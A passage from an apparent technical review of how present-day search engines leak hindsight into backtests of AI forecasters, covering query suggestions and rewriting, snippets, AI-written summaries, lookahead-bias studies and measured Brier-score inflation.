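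One comparison in the study resembles a forecasting question. Before the 2019 European election, parties chose lead candidates from several nominees. Suggestions for the winners changed more around the election than those for the losers, but the coefficient differed by only 0.021 on average over the two years, and the comparison covered just 14 politicians. How much a list changes therefore seems a poor guide to who won. The wording of the suggestions could be a much better guide, but Pradel and colleagues did not analyse it systematically.

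Other monitoring is consistent with these results. In *Computational Methods in Professional Communication*, Calero Valdez, Adam and colleagues (2020) found "lauren sanchez" and "divorce court" among the suggestions for Jeff Bezos between January and March 2019. They started collecting two weeks after he announced his divorce, so they had no earlier list for comparison. In *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results for Politics*, Bonart and Schaer (2018) followed 16 German political queries for two months around the 2017 election. Most lists were fairly stable, but both the suggestions and the results for "CSU", the Bavarian conservative party, changed sharply around election day.

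Suggestions that appear quickly may also disappear quickly. If a team searched for Merkel today, newer phrases might have replaced those of June 2019. The leak is therefore likely to be largest for questions that resolved shortly before *T*. Developers often prefer such questions because a language model is less likely to have learned their answers in training.

### When an AI forecaster sees suggestions

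An AI agent that operates a web browser can see everything a person would, including autocomplete entries as it types. A program that sends a finished query to a search API, a service that returns results as data, normally skips autocomplete but may still receive other suggestions. DataForSEO's sample response has a field for spelling corrections as well as the block of related searches. Microsoft's *SearchAPI* documentation describes a connector that returns related searches and "inline questions" with the ordinary results. Apify, a marketplace for web-scraping tools, lists one that can return "People also ask" questions with full answers or, in a faster mode, only ordinary results.

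Search-result fields such as related searches affect a backtest only if the forecasting system passes them to the model or uses them to choose the next search. El Lahib and colleagues describe a pipeline that does neither. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries from each question's title and background, and the program then collected about 100 web addresses and fetched the pages. If a paper reports only that its forecaster used Google through an API, readers cannot tell whether the model received related searches. The developers could check by looking for those fields in the model's input.

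No published study appears to have measured how much suggestions improve AI forecasters' scores in backtests. El Lahib and colleagues examined the text of pages, and Paleka and colleagues collected examples involving dates and rankings. The audits of suggestions about politicians show that events can change suggestions, but they did not involve forecasters.

### Queries rewritten by the search service

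A pipeline that discards every suggestion can still search with hindsight if a current model rewrites its queries. Some search services shorten a long question, add related terms, or split it into several searches. Google's AI Mode, for example, breaks a question into subtopics and searches for them at the same time. The service may return only the results, without showing the developer the rewritten queries.

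In a backtest set in June 2019, a forecaster might search for "pandemic risks in China". A rewriting model trained in 2026 might split this into searches for bird flu, live animal markets and coronavirus research in Wuhan. With the date filter applied, all three would return genuine pages from before June 2019. But the forecaster would read far more about coronaviruses than its own query called for, and checking the pages' dates would not reveal why.

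Because query rewriting changes the search words themselves, developers can detect it more easily than a change in how the engine ranks pages for the same words, if the service reports its rewritten queries or lets them turn rewriting off.

### Queries written with hindsight

The forecasting pipeline can introduce the same problem before it contacts a search service, because a language model usually writes the queries. Suppose a backtest includes the question, dated January 2023, of whether a large American bank will fail that year. Silicon Valley Bank failed that March after it lost money on bonds and depositors withdrew their mostly uninsured money. A model trained before the failure might search for recession forecasts and commercial property loans, while one trained later might search for "unrealised bond losses" and "uninsured deposits".

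A shrewd analyst could have written those queries in January 2023, so nothing in them is obviously anachronistic. The model could write them without explicitly remembering the failure, as long as it had learned from later text that bond losses and uninsured deposits matter when assessing banks. Telling it to act as if it were January 2023 would not remove that association.

Developers may overlook this leak if they use separate models for forecasting and query writing. They might choose a forecasting model trained before the event, then have a newer, cheaper model write the search queries. The forecaster would then receive articles found using queries from a model whose training data includes the outcome.

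A model's stated cutoff date is not a reliable safeguard either. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it could have guessed, because news reports in October had discussed a possible visit. But a model that denies knowing about an event could still use what it knows when it chooses search terms.

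Paleka and colleagues treat a model's release date as a firmer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff, provided that nobody later adds newer facts to its system prompt. In a backtest with search, that limit has to apply to both the forecaster and the model that writes the queries. A developer could estimate how much the query writer's later knowledge affects forecasts by having an older and a newer model write queries for the same questions and comparing the resulting forecasts. The comparison would be imperfect because the newer model may also be better at writing queries.

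## Snippets, answer boxes and generated summaries

A forecaster often reads only the title and snippet that the engine displays for each page, sometimes with an answer above the results and perhaps a summary from a language model. Software running at *T* chooses or writes all of this text.

### How an engine chooses a snippet

According to *Control your snippets in search results*, Google creates snippets mainly from the page's text and tries to show the part most relevant to the search. The same page can therefore have different snippets for different queries. Google sometimes uses the site owner's description from the page's code instead, if it describes the page better.

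Google doesn't explain how it scores the text. A simple method would be to take the stored copy of the page, split it into passages, score each one against the query *q*, and show the winner:

> snippet = the passage *p* with the highest score(*p*, *q*)

For a search on the regional bank's name and "outlook", the engine at *t* might have scored the long profile's opening lines at 0.62 and its ninth paragraph, on the bond holdings, at 0.55. At *T* the scores might be 0.60 and 0.71. The engine shows only the highest-scoring passage, so the forecaster would see the ninth paragraph instead of the opening lines. A search for the bank's "bond losses" would probably have shown the ninth paragraph at *t* as well, so this kind of hindsight matters most for general queries.

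A snippet can also quote text that someone added to the page after *t*, which makes it a content leak. El Lahib and colleagues give two examples from a question, opened in November 2021, on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Their date-filtered search returned a 2017 missile database whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a box of related stories, one of which described a launch in December 2023. They found this text in the full pages and did not examine snippets. But a search engine that had stored the later text could quote it in a snippet, since it would match a query about missile launches well, and the forecaster would then learn the answer without opening the page.

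Developers who check only the full pages can miss such a leak, because the snippet comes from the engine's stored copy and the page may have changed again by the time a program fetches it. They need to check the snippet itself, but even that will not help if the engine has picked a revealing sentence from the original article, because every word of it is old. To detect that, they would need the snippet that the engine showed at *t*. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, lists snippets among its reasons for considering date-limited Google searches too leaky for backtests, but its *Backtesting with LLMs* does not estimate how much of the leakage comes from snippets.

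### Titles, answer boxes and knowledge panels

A search result's title can differ from the publisher's headline. Google's *Influencing your title links in search results* lists the sources for these titles, which include the page's headings, other prominent text and the text of links to the page. If a journalist uses the words "early warning of the collapse" to link to an old article, those words could in principle become the article's title in the results. This is most likely when Google cannot read the page and has to rely on link text from other sites.

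Google may also correct a title that looks out of date. In its example, a university page still has the title "2020 admissions criteria" in its code, but the heading that visitors see now says 2021, so Google shows the 2021 version. In a backtest, this would put newer text at the top of an old result.

Language models could make titles depend even more on the query. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) quotes Google as saying it had run a small experiment to match titles more closely to the query. In one case, a language model generated a new headline from the text of an article in The Verge, a technology news site. Google said it had no plans to release the feature widely. It was also testing Web Guide, a search tool that gives every result an AI-generated description.

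A featured snippet is a box at the top of the results that answers the user's question with an extract from a web page. Google says it chooses the extract based on how well it answers the question and how helpful it is, and that user feedback helps it find better answers. It also says it generates these extracts differently from ordinary snippets to make them easier to read.

Google also says that featured snippets, unlike ordinary results, should not contradict well-established or expert consensus on civic, historical, medical and scientific subjects of public interest. It does not say which date's consensus counts, but presumably it means the current one. In February 2020, for example, US health officials were advising the public not to buy face masks, but by April they were recommending face coverings. A search restricted to February 2020 might now be less likely to feature a page with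 the original advice, although the page could still appear among the ordinary results.

A knowledge panel is a box of facts about a person, company or place, drawn from Google's Knowledge Graph. It is not a web page with a publication date, so a date filter has no obvious date to compare with the cutoff. If a panel appeared beside the search results in a backtest about an election, it could list the winner as the current office-holder.

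Google's guides to snippets, titles and featured snippets do not mention date filters. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google's John Mueller has confirmed that the date filter does not restore past rankings, so titles and snippets are probably as of *T* too. Developers would have to test whether the filter restricts the choice of a featured answer or hides the knowledge panel.

### AI Overviews and summaries from search APIs

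An AI Overview is an answer that a language model writes from several web pages, with links to them. Google says its AI features use its core ranking systems to retrieve "relevant, up-to-date web pages" from its index, then generate a response from the information in those pages. The model may also send several related queries. A backtest needs to avoid up-to-date pages because they may reveal the outcome being forecast.

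Google's guide to these features does not mention date filters either. If an overview appeared above date-filtered results but drew on the whole index, it could include the outcome itself. Even if it drew only on pages that passed the filter, a current language model would still write the overview.

Some search APIs have a similar optional field, which contains a short answer to the query or a summary of each page. A developer who uses this field needs to know whether the date limit applies to the pages used to write the text, and when the training data of the model that writes it ends. The date limit is fairly easy to test by asking about well-known events from after the cutoff and looking for facts that were not public by then. This test would reveal little about the training data, because a model can be influenced by an outcome without mentioning it.

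### How a summary can give away an outcome

A January 2023 article about Silicon Valley Bank might say that funding for start-ups has slowed, that the chief executive is confident about the year ahead, and that the bank has large unrealised losses on its bonds but does not expect to sell them. A model trained before the bank failed in March might summarise the article as "The bank expects a steady year despite slower funding for start-ups." A model trained after the failure might write, "The bank has large unrealised losses on its bonds and depends on start-ups whose funding has slowed."

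Both summaries are accurate, and neither mentions a failure. The second gives more weight to the losses and leaves out the chief executive's confidence and the bank's reason for thinking the losses would not matter. A forecaster that reads only the second summary is likely to give a higher probability of failure than one that reads the article.

A summary can also name something that the article did not. On 31 December 2019, reporters wrote about a pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan. If a model summarises one of those reports as "early cases of COVID-19", the summary reveals to the forecaster that the outbreak became important enough to get a widely known name. A developer could catch this leak by searching for words that did not exist at *t*, but that search would miss the leak in the bank summary, which contains no such words.

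*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) attributes a model's knowledge of outcomes to training data that contain both the original news and later articles about its consequences. For instance, a model learns both that a company announced a loan and that its share price then jumped.

Odd emphasis in a summary can also have causes other than hindsight. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models' summaries were slightly more similar to the beginning of a text than to its middle or end. Depending on the model and dataset, average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. A summary that leaves out the ninth paragraph may just reflect this tendency. One that leads with it is more suspicious, but the prompt might have asked for risks, so a single summary can't show whether hindsight was the cause.

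### Tests on earnings calls, biographies and GDP

Researchers in economics have tested whether language models use later knowledge when they process old material. Most of them call the problem lookahead bias. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it with the equation

> *Y* = μ(*X*) + ε

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the old text, and μ(*X*) is the best prediction that anyone could have made from the text and what was known at the time. The remainder, ε, is unpredictable by definition. If a model's predictions are correlated with ε, the model must be using later information. The difficulty is to find outcomes for which ε is large and everybody agrees that it was unpredictable.

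Sarkar and Vafa's first test used the opening remarks from 1,000 earnings calls held between September and November 2019, in which company executives discussed results with investors. They gave the first 2,000 characters of each to Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose training data ran into the 2020s, and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. In the prompt, they told it to consider only information up to the call.

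Sarkar and Vafa instructed the model to ignore later information, but it still mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its answers, although the term did not exist yet. Without the instruction, the share rose to 12.2%.

They then looked for subtler signs by repeating the test with calls from autumn 2018 and asking for risks in 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of those answers, compared with 8.0% for 2020. Adding "supply chain" raised the shares to 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020. This comparison is weaker, because executives may have had good reasons to worry more about supply chains in late 2019. But it is closer to the bank example, since a model can mention an ordinary risk more often because it has learned what happened next.

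The second test used elections to the US House of Representatives from 2014 to 2022. Sarkar and Vafa found biographies of both leading candidates for 732 contested races on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and asked the model who was more likely to win. Even in races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, it picked the winner 70–80% of the time. A good analyst might do somewhat better than a coin toss in such races, but probably not that well. However, online biographies change after elections, and if any of the texts contained later information, part of the accuracy would come from a content leak and not from the model's training.

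Hiding names and dates is not a reliable remedy. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from the earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies, and 61% when they also removed product names.

A Federal Reserve working paper used a more indirect test. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the first published figure for US GDP growth in past quarters, and told it not to use anything from after the quarter in question. They then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the following quarter. For a quarter *k*, the two quantities are

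> error(*k*) = published growth(*k*) − model's estimate(*k*)
>
> surprise(*k* + 1) = published growth(*k* + 1) − professional forecast(*k* + 1)

The forecast is the median from a survey of professional forecasters taken during quarter *k*. If the model uses no information from the future, its error for one quarter should be unrelated to a surprise in the next.

In a simple comparison, Crane and colleagues found no significant relationship between the estimate for the current quarter and surprise growth in the next quarter. They did find one after controlling for the professional forecast and for growth in the current and two previous quarters. In the data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the estimate for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher for each percentage point of surprise growth in the next quarter. The relationship was stronger for 1960–1989, at 0.27 points, but there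 was none in the full period with 2020 included. They call the evidence preliminary, and it depends on the professional forecasts being reasonably efficient.

Crane and colleagues found clearer signs that the model mixes up different versions of the same figure. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after they first publish it. When asked for the first published figure, the model gave estimates that behaved like an average weighted about 66% on that figure and 34% on the fully revised one.

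The more recent models Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have failed a different test. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gave them some economic statistics and asked for a forecast, with an instruction to use no other knowledge from after a given cutoff. It then changed the supposed date of the forecast to one far beyond the model's release, but kept the statistics and the cutoff the same. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times.

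### How far these results apply to summaries

All these tests asked for predictions or remembered figures, and none asked for a summary of a search result. A model asked for a prediction is encouraged to go beyond the text, whereas a model asked for a summary is supposed to stay with it, and has little reason to recall a GDP figure from memory when the article gives one. "COVID-19" would therefore probably appear in fewer than 6.8% of summaries of the same earnings calls.

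But a summary written for a forecaster differs from an ordinary one because the developer usually gives the model the forecasting question and asks for the details that bear on it. To decide which details of an earnings call bear on the company's prospects for 2020, the model has to make much the same judgement as in Sarkar and Vafa's first test. The results are good evidence that hindsight can affect such judgements, but they do not give a usable estimate of how often it does.

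Studies of stock prices come closer to what a forecasting system does with news, because the models score old texts, but their findings differ on the size of the problem. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) trained models only on text available at each date and used them to forecast stock returns from news. It found the bias from later training data "relatively modest", though it varied with the model and the application. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained on data up to the year before each headline with the latest model in the same series, and concluded that later training data inflated predictive performance. Since stock returns are very hard to predict, neither result translates easily into a Brier score on questions about elections or product launches.

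No published study appears to have directly measured how a summary of an old article changes when the model writing it has learned the outcome.

### Forecasters that summarise and score articles

Many forecasting systems summarise search results themselves. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described an early example. A language model rated news articles for relevance to the question and summarised the most relevant ones, and another model made the forecast from the summaries.

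Sarkar and Vafa list this work among the studies that kept to a period after their models' training data ended. If this holds for every model in the system, including the summariser, the summaries cannot contain hindsight from training. Switching to a newer summariser, for example to rerun the questions after the provider retired the old one, would cause the same problem as a newer query writer.

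The rating step can do as much harm as the summary. Suppose a search returns a balanced set of 30 old articles, 15 leaning towards "yes" and 15 towards "no", and the rating model keeps ten. If a newer model rates the articles that proved right as slightly more relevant, it might keep six of them and four of the others. This tilts the evidence just as later ranking can.

Systems that quote articles instead of summarising them have to make a similar choice when the articles are long. El Lahib and colleagues shortened pages of more than 7,680 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) with a method called maximal marginal relevance. It picks one passage at a time, and prefers those that match the question but do not repeat what it has already picked:

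> next passage = the *p* with the highest λ × sim(*p*, *q*) − (1 − λ) × max sim(*p*, *s*)

Here sim measures the similarity of two texts, *s* is any passage already chosen, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and variety. If the similarity scores come from an embedding model trained after the outcome, hindsight can affect which passages are chosen, just as it can affect a ranking.

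The same concern applies whenever a current model rewrites old text before the forecaster sees it, including when an automated reviewer replaces pages with approved summaries.

### Comparing summaries from before and after the event

Developers could measure this kind of hindsight by having two models summarise the same articles, one trained before the event and one after it. The articles must be stored copies with no text added later, and both models should get the same prompt and word limit. Because a model's output varies between runs, each should write several summaries of every article. A third model, whose training data does not include the outcome, then forecasts the event from each summary, and the developers compare the Brier scores for the two sets of summaries.

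The two summarisers should differ as little as possible apart from their training cutoff. *DatedGPT* provides a template, because each model in the series is trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. It also shows how to check that a model has not seen data from after its cutoff. The model trained on data up to 2020 was increasingly poor at predicting company headlines from later years, as expected if it had never seen them.

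The models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) can follow instructions, and the earliest was trained on no text from after 1999. The paper suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size, such as Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat. This comparison is easy, but the two groups differ in more than the dates of their training text. Both are also much smaller than the models people use for forecasting, and a small model may have learned too little about an event to be influenced by it.

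A newer model may also just write better summaries. To allow for that, the test needs a second set of articles about events that happened after both models' training data ended. Neither model can have hindsight about those, so any improvement there must come from skill. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

| Events | Older summariser | Newer summariser | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
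| Known only to the newer model | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| Unknown to both models | 0.210 | 0.204 | 0.006 |

Skill does not explain 0.020 − 0.006 = 0.014 of the improvement. Some of that could still be legitimate, because the newer model's training data also covers events that were public before the article appeared but came too late for the older model's training data. This background can help the newer model interpret the article. Eliseev and Seleznev describe a related bias, in which a model forecasts better for periods that its training data covers well. Developers can reduce the effect by choosing articles published within a few weeks of the end of the older model's training data.

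The scores would show how much the summaries help. To find out why they help, someone would have to list the facts in each article and compare which ones each model kept in its summaries. Suppose the newer model mentioned the failed bank's bond losses much more often than the older model did, but mentioned surviving banks' bond losses no more often. The most likely explanation would be that the newer model knew which bank had failed.

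## How much present-day search changes forecasting scores

One experiment directly tests the effect of ranking, but none does so for query suggestions or summaries. Three other experiments compare Brier scores with and without leaks of all kinds. Most of the score inflation they found seems to come from text written after the forecast date, but none of them isolates how much ranking contributed.

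### Direct tests of ranking

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), an engineering benchmark, includes the direct test in its appendix. The benchmark gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks and let them search the web as it stood on 1 October 2026, using Snapshot, a service from the search company Exa. According to Exa's *Changelog* (2026), Snapshot searches the web as it was at a chosen time, using stored versions of pages that go back two decades.

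Using stored versions should prevent most content leaks, and in tests the service returned none of 1,100 objects created after their cutoffs. But Cole and colleagues also report that, in a matched-pair test, Snapshot slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does.

A matched-pair test compares two items that looked alike at the cutoff but fared differently afterwards. For example, a researcher might pick two papers on the same subject that were published in the same month and had similar citation counts at the cutoff, but only one of which later became famous. The researcher then searches for the subject and notes which paper ranks higher. If the ranking doesn't reflect hindsight, the paper that became famous should rank higher in about half of the pairs. The searches for "jan 6" and "October 7" had no such baseline.

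Cole and colleagues report the direction of the result but not the number of pairs, the matching method or the size of the preference. They also don't make clear whether they or Exa ran the test. The number of pairs matters because a slight preference is hard to detect in a small sample. If the item that became famous came first in 55% of pairs, a test would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level.

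The matching may also have been imperfect. A paper that became famous may have been more useful from the start in ways its early citation count did not show, and a good search engine would have ranked it higher even at the cutoff. This might explain the similarity between snapshot and live search, but the two might instead share a ranker that has learned from later data. Search results saved at the cutoff date would separate these explanations by showing whether the engine already ranked the same papers higher.

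Even if hindsight fully explains why search results favour things that later became prominent, this bias would mainly help forecasters with open-ended questions, such as which package will have the most downloads next year.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open prediction-market questions, has used search results captured in advance to audit what it calls time-gated search, which is supposed to return only what was available before a set time. Tao and colleagues report that Prophet Arena acknowledges ranking leakage in this kind of search, and that its leak-detection method can fail. They give no figure for either problem. The acknowledgement is useful because it comes from people who run such a system, but it doesn't show how much the leakage changes a score.

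### How often date-filtered results contain later information

El Lahib and colleagues measured content leaks on a much larger scale. They took 393 resolved questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and set each question's cutoff to the day it opened. Searches with Google's date filter produced 38,879 pages, or about 99 per question. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

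An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each page with the question and its answer, and graded any later information from 0 to 4. A grade of 1 meant the information was on topic but did not help, 2 meant it gave a weak hint, 3 meant it strongly suggested the answer or settled part of it, and 4 meant it gave the answer directly.

| Questions with at least one page graded | Google | DuckDuckGo |
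|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On both engines, about a third of the individual pages contained later information. On Google, the share fell from 46.3% for questions that opened in 2021 to 26.6% for those that opened in 2025, presumably because owners had had less time to update the pages. Choosing recent questions therefore reduces content leaks but still leaves many.

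The percentage of questions with leaks depends on how many pages the forecaster reads. The questions that El Lahib and colleagues used for forecasting all had at least one page with the direct answer, and they averaged 2.6 such pages. Ten pages picked at random from 99 would include at least one of them about 23% of the time. Since 41% of all questions have such a page, a forecaster that read ten random pages would find the direct answer for roughly 10% of all questions.

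But search engines favor pages that match the query rather than picking pages at random, and a page that answers the question is likely to match a query about it well. A forecaster that reads only the top ten results may therefore see the answer far more often than this sum implies.

### What the leaks were worth

To find out how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 of the questions whose answers had leaked through Google's results. The yes-or-no questions all opened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model answered each one with no pages, with only pages without leaks, and with only pages that leaked the answer to various degrees.

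| Pages given to the forecaster | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Grade 0 (clean) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With strongly leaking pages (grades 3 and 4), the mean score was 0.134 better than with clean pages, about five times the gap between the best and worst models in ForecastGym. The median scores of 0.102 and 0.014 correspond to the forecaster giving the true outcome probabilities of about 68% and 88% on a typical question. The means are much higher than the medians because the forecaster was confidently wrong on some questions.

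The pages that gave the direct answer helped the forecaster less on their own than together with the pages graded 3. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the extra pages provided corroboration and kept the forecaster from overreacting to something it had misread. Grading errors are another possible reason. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model to grade the pages and make the forecasts, and they caution that it could misread a page the same way both times.

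The difference of 0.134 is probably larger than the inflation in an ordinary backtest. The forecaster read only leaking pages, whereas a real search would have mixed about five strongly leaking pages with more than seventy clean ones. Every question tested also had at least one page with the direct answer. If leaks helped only on the 41% of questions where Google returned such a page, and by the same amount on each, the average inflation would be 0.41 × 0.134 = 0.055. This estimate is rough because it ignores another 30% of questions, where the strongest page was graded 3, and assumes that clean pages would not distract the forecaster from the leaking ones.

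### The same searches before and after the outcome

Tao and colleagues came closer to an ordinary backtest by running the same queries before and after the outcome was known. They used 60 settled questions from ForecastGym, 44 of them about sports and culture. For each, they had saved search results from shortly before the event. After the question settled, they reran two of the original queries, one asking for the latest evidence and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen.

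The study used three search services with a filter that could exclude later pages. Tavily returns page content chosen for language models, Exa searches its own index by meaning, and Serper returns Google's ranked results. A language model given the outcome marked the results that contained later information and judged whether they nearly stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the filtered results and from the results Tavily had returned before the event.

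| Search results | Items with later information | Questions with the answer all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the event | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The figures for the saved results are above zero, mostly because the judging model gave false positives or because some answers were already public before the event. For example, a film's review score might already have passed the threshold in the question.

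The date filters in Tavily, Exa and Serper each failed differently. Tavily doesn't date its results, so nobody can check its filter. Exa removed every result it had dated after the cutoff, but let through the 61% that had no date. Of the results Serper returned, 12% were still dated after the cutoff. The leaks were mostly final scores, company earnings and software changelogs. By the strictest measure, Exa's filter gave no protection, since its filtered results revealed the answer to slightly more questions than its unfiltered results, which did so for 90%.

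Gemini scored significantly better with Tavily and Exa than with the saved results. Both scores were also better than the market's 0.176 shortly before the events, measured on the full set of 144 settled questions. A developer who ran only the later searches might have concluded that Gemini could easily beat the market, when it had trailed the market by 0.042 on live evidence.

Only the Tavily comparison uses the same service before and after. The Exa and Serper comparisons use saved Tavily results as an imperfect baseline. On the full set of questions, Gemini scored 0.218 with Tavily's live results, 0.213 with Exa's and 0.255 with Serper's. If those gaps also held for the 60 questions, the inflation would be about 0.139 for Exa, instead of the 0.144 in the table, and about 0.067 for Serper, instead of 0.030. The small, statistically insignificant improvement with Serper may therefore understate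 the problem with date-filtered Google results.

These differences combine content leaks with any effect of ranking. Still, scores tend to improve with the share of questions whose answers the search results revealed. From the saved Tavily results to the filtered Exa results, that share rises by 82 percentage points and the score improves by 0.144. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.136 for filtered Tavily, where the observed score was 0.137, and 0.166 for Serper, which scored somewhat worse than that. Four points are limited evidence, but they are what we would expect if leaked answers caused most of the inflation.

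The design also gave ranking leakage little time to develop. The questions closed within two weeks of selection, and apparently only weeks passed between the saved searches and the later ones. An old article could gain clicks in that time but had little time to collect links, and a search company might not yet have retrained its ranker. A backtest on questions from two years ago allows much more time for these changes.

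### Stored pages compared with a publication-date filter

Cole and colleagues tested whether Snapshot kept out later information by having a model use its results to forecast 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model's Brier score matched that of the market price at each question's cutoff. When the model used search with only a publication-date filter, its score was 0.052 better than the market's.

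If the same engine ranked the pages in both conditions, any hindsight in its ranking would have helped the forecaster both times and largely cancelled out of the comparison. The 0.052 would then mainly reflect content leaks. It is smaller than the inflation with Tavily or Exa in ForecastGym, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the questions, dates and probably the model were different.

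The result with Snapshot is harder to interpret. The model matched the market rather than beating it by a wide margin, which would have been a warning of leakage, but even a tie may be too good. All the models that Tao and colleagues tested on live evidence did worse than the market. Just before the events, the gap ranged from 0.032 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 5. If the model in Cole and colleagues' check would also have trailed the market without hindsight, its score could be inflated by a few hundredths, whether from ranking, the model's training data or leaks that Snapshot missed.

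The tie could also have arisen without a leak, if traders priced these 150 questions less accurately than those in ForecastGym or if the forecasting system was better. Cole and colleagues do not report an interval for the result. If the difference between the model's score and the market's had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the 95% interval with 150 questions would be about ±0.03. The tie therefore makes a large leak unlikely but cannot rule out one as big as the usual gap between good models.

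In a separate audit of Snapshot, 3 of 300 search sessions for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries returned text that was from after the cutoff or couldn't be dated. Those rates are far too low to produce the kind of inflation that Tao and colleagues found, unless news pages leak much more often than papers and code.

### What the clean pages imply about ranking

The best published evidence against a large ranking effect comes from El Lahib and colleagues' forecasting results with clean pages, in which the grading model found no later text. Google still selected those pages at the retrieval date, using the information available to it by then. If today's ranking strongly favoured old articles that proved right, these pages should have helped the forecaster. They improved the mean score only from 0.244 to 0.242 and made the median slightly worse.

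That 0.002 is the sum of several effects:

> gain from clean pages = value of the old news + hindsight in the selection − harm from distracting or misleading pages

The first two terms should normally be positive. Their sum could be large only if distraction did almost as much harm. In the earlier example with ten articles, a ranking that made two-thirds of the pages lean towards the true outcome improved the score by 0.142. An effect that large would probably have been visible here, even with some distraction.

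A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. If the change from adding clean pages had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the 95% interval for the average change over 93 questions would extend about 0.04 in either direction. An improvement of 0.03, which is enough to reorder the models in ForecastGym, would be smaller than that margin.

The forecaster may also have been poor at using old evidence of any kind. Gemini improved by 0.082 when it received the recorded evidence in ForecastGym, where the pages dated from the days before the event. El Lahib and colleagues set the cutoff to the day a question opened, which can be long before it resolves, so their clean pages may have contained less useful news. But gpt-oss-120b also received about 74 of these pages at once. It might identify an answer that a page stated outright but miss that a modest majority of the articles leaned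 one way, which a stronger model might detect.

Ranking also has less effect when the forecaster reads most of the relevant pages. Suppose a search engine has indexed 90 relevant old pages and the forecaster reads 74 of them. A ranker from the forecast date and one from today would have to return mostly the same 74 pages, though their top ten could be entirely different. Most forecasting systems read far fewer than 74 pages per question, so they could be more exposed to ranking leakage than this experiment suggests.

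Removing the leaking pages may also have removed some of the ranking effect. An old page that an event made famous is more likely to contain later additions, and a grade above 0 would have excluded it from the clean set. The remaining pages would tend to be obscure ones that nobody revised, which are the least likely to have risen in the rankings.

The choice of questions could bias the result in either direction. Google had returned the direct answer to all 93, so people had written about these events afterwards, and that later attention should raise old articles in the rankings. This makes the absence of a gain more convincing. But the questions all opened in 2025, so later events had less time to affect links and training data than they would for a question from 2021.

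### A comparison that separates content from selection

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to run the same forecaster twice on pages from the same collection of old pages, once with a ranker from the forecast date *t* choosing and ordering them and once with a ranker from the retrieval date *T*. Both runs must use each page's text as it was at *t*, the same queries, the same number of pages and the same method of shortening them. The forecaster must also not know the outcome from its training.

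Write B(text, ranker) for the average Brier score, where each entry gives the date of the text or the ranker. B(*t*, *t*) is then the score in a backtest without hindsight from search, and B(*T*, *T*) is the score with an ordinary date-filtered search. The total inflation splits into two parts:

> B(*t*, *t*) − B(*T*, *T*) = [B(*t*, *t*) − B(*t*, *T*)] + [B(*t*, *T*) − B(*T*, *T*)]

The first bracket is the effect of selection, because only the ranker changes. The second is the effect of content, because the ranker stays the same and today's versions of the pages, including any misdated ones, replace the old text.

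A fourth condition, B(*T*, *t*), would show whether the two effects reinforce each other. Here an older ranker searches today's text. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Ranker of date *t* | Ranker of date *T* | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text as of *t* | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.015 |
| Date-filtered text as of *T* | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.040 |
| Effect of content | 0.070 | 0.095 | |

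The total inflation is 0.220 − 0.110 = 0.110. Selection accounts for 0.015 of this if the pages contain only old text, but 0.040 if some of them leak, because the newer ranker places the leaking pages higher. For a team that already uses stored pages, the relevant figure is 0.015. A team that relies on a date filter is exposed to both selection and leaking text, and could remove more than 0.070 of the inflation by fixing the text alone.

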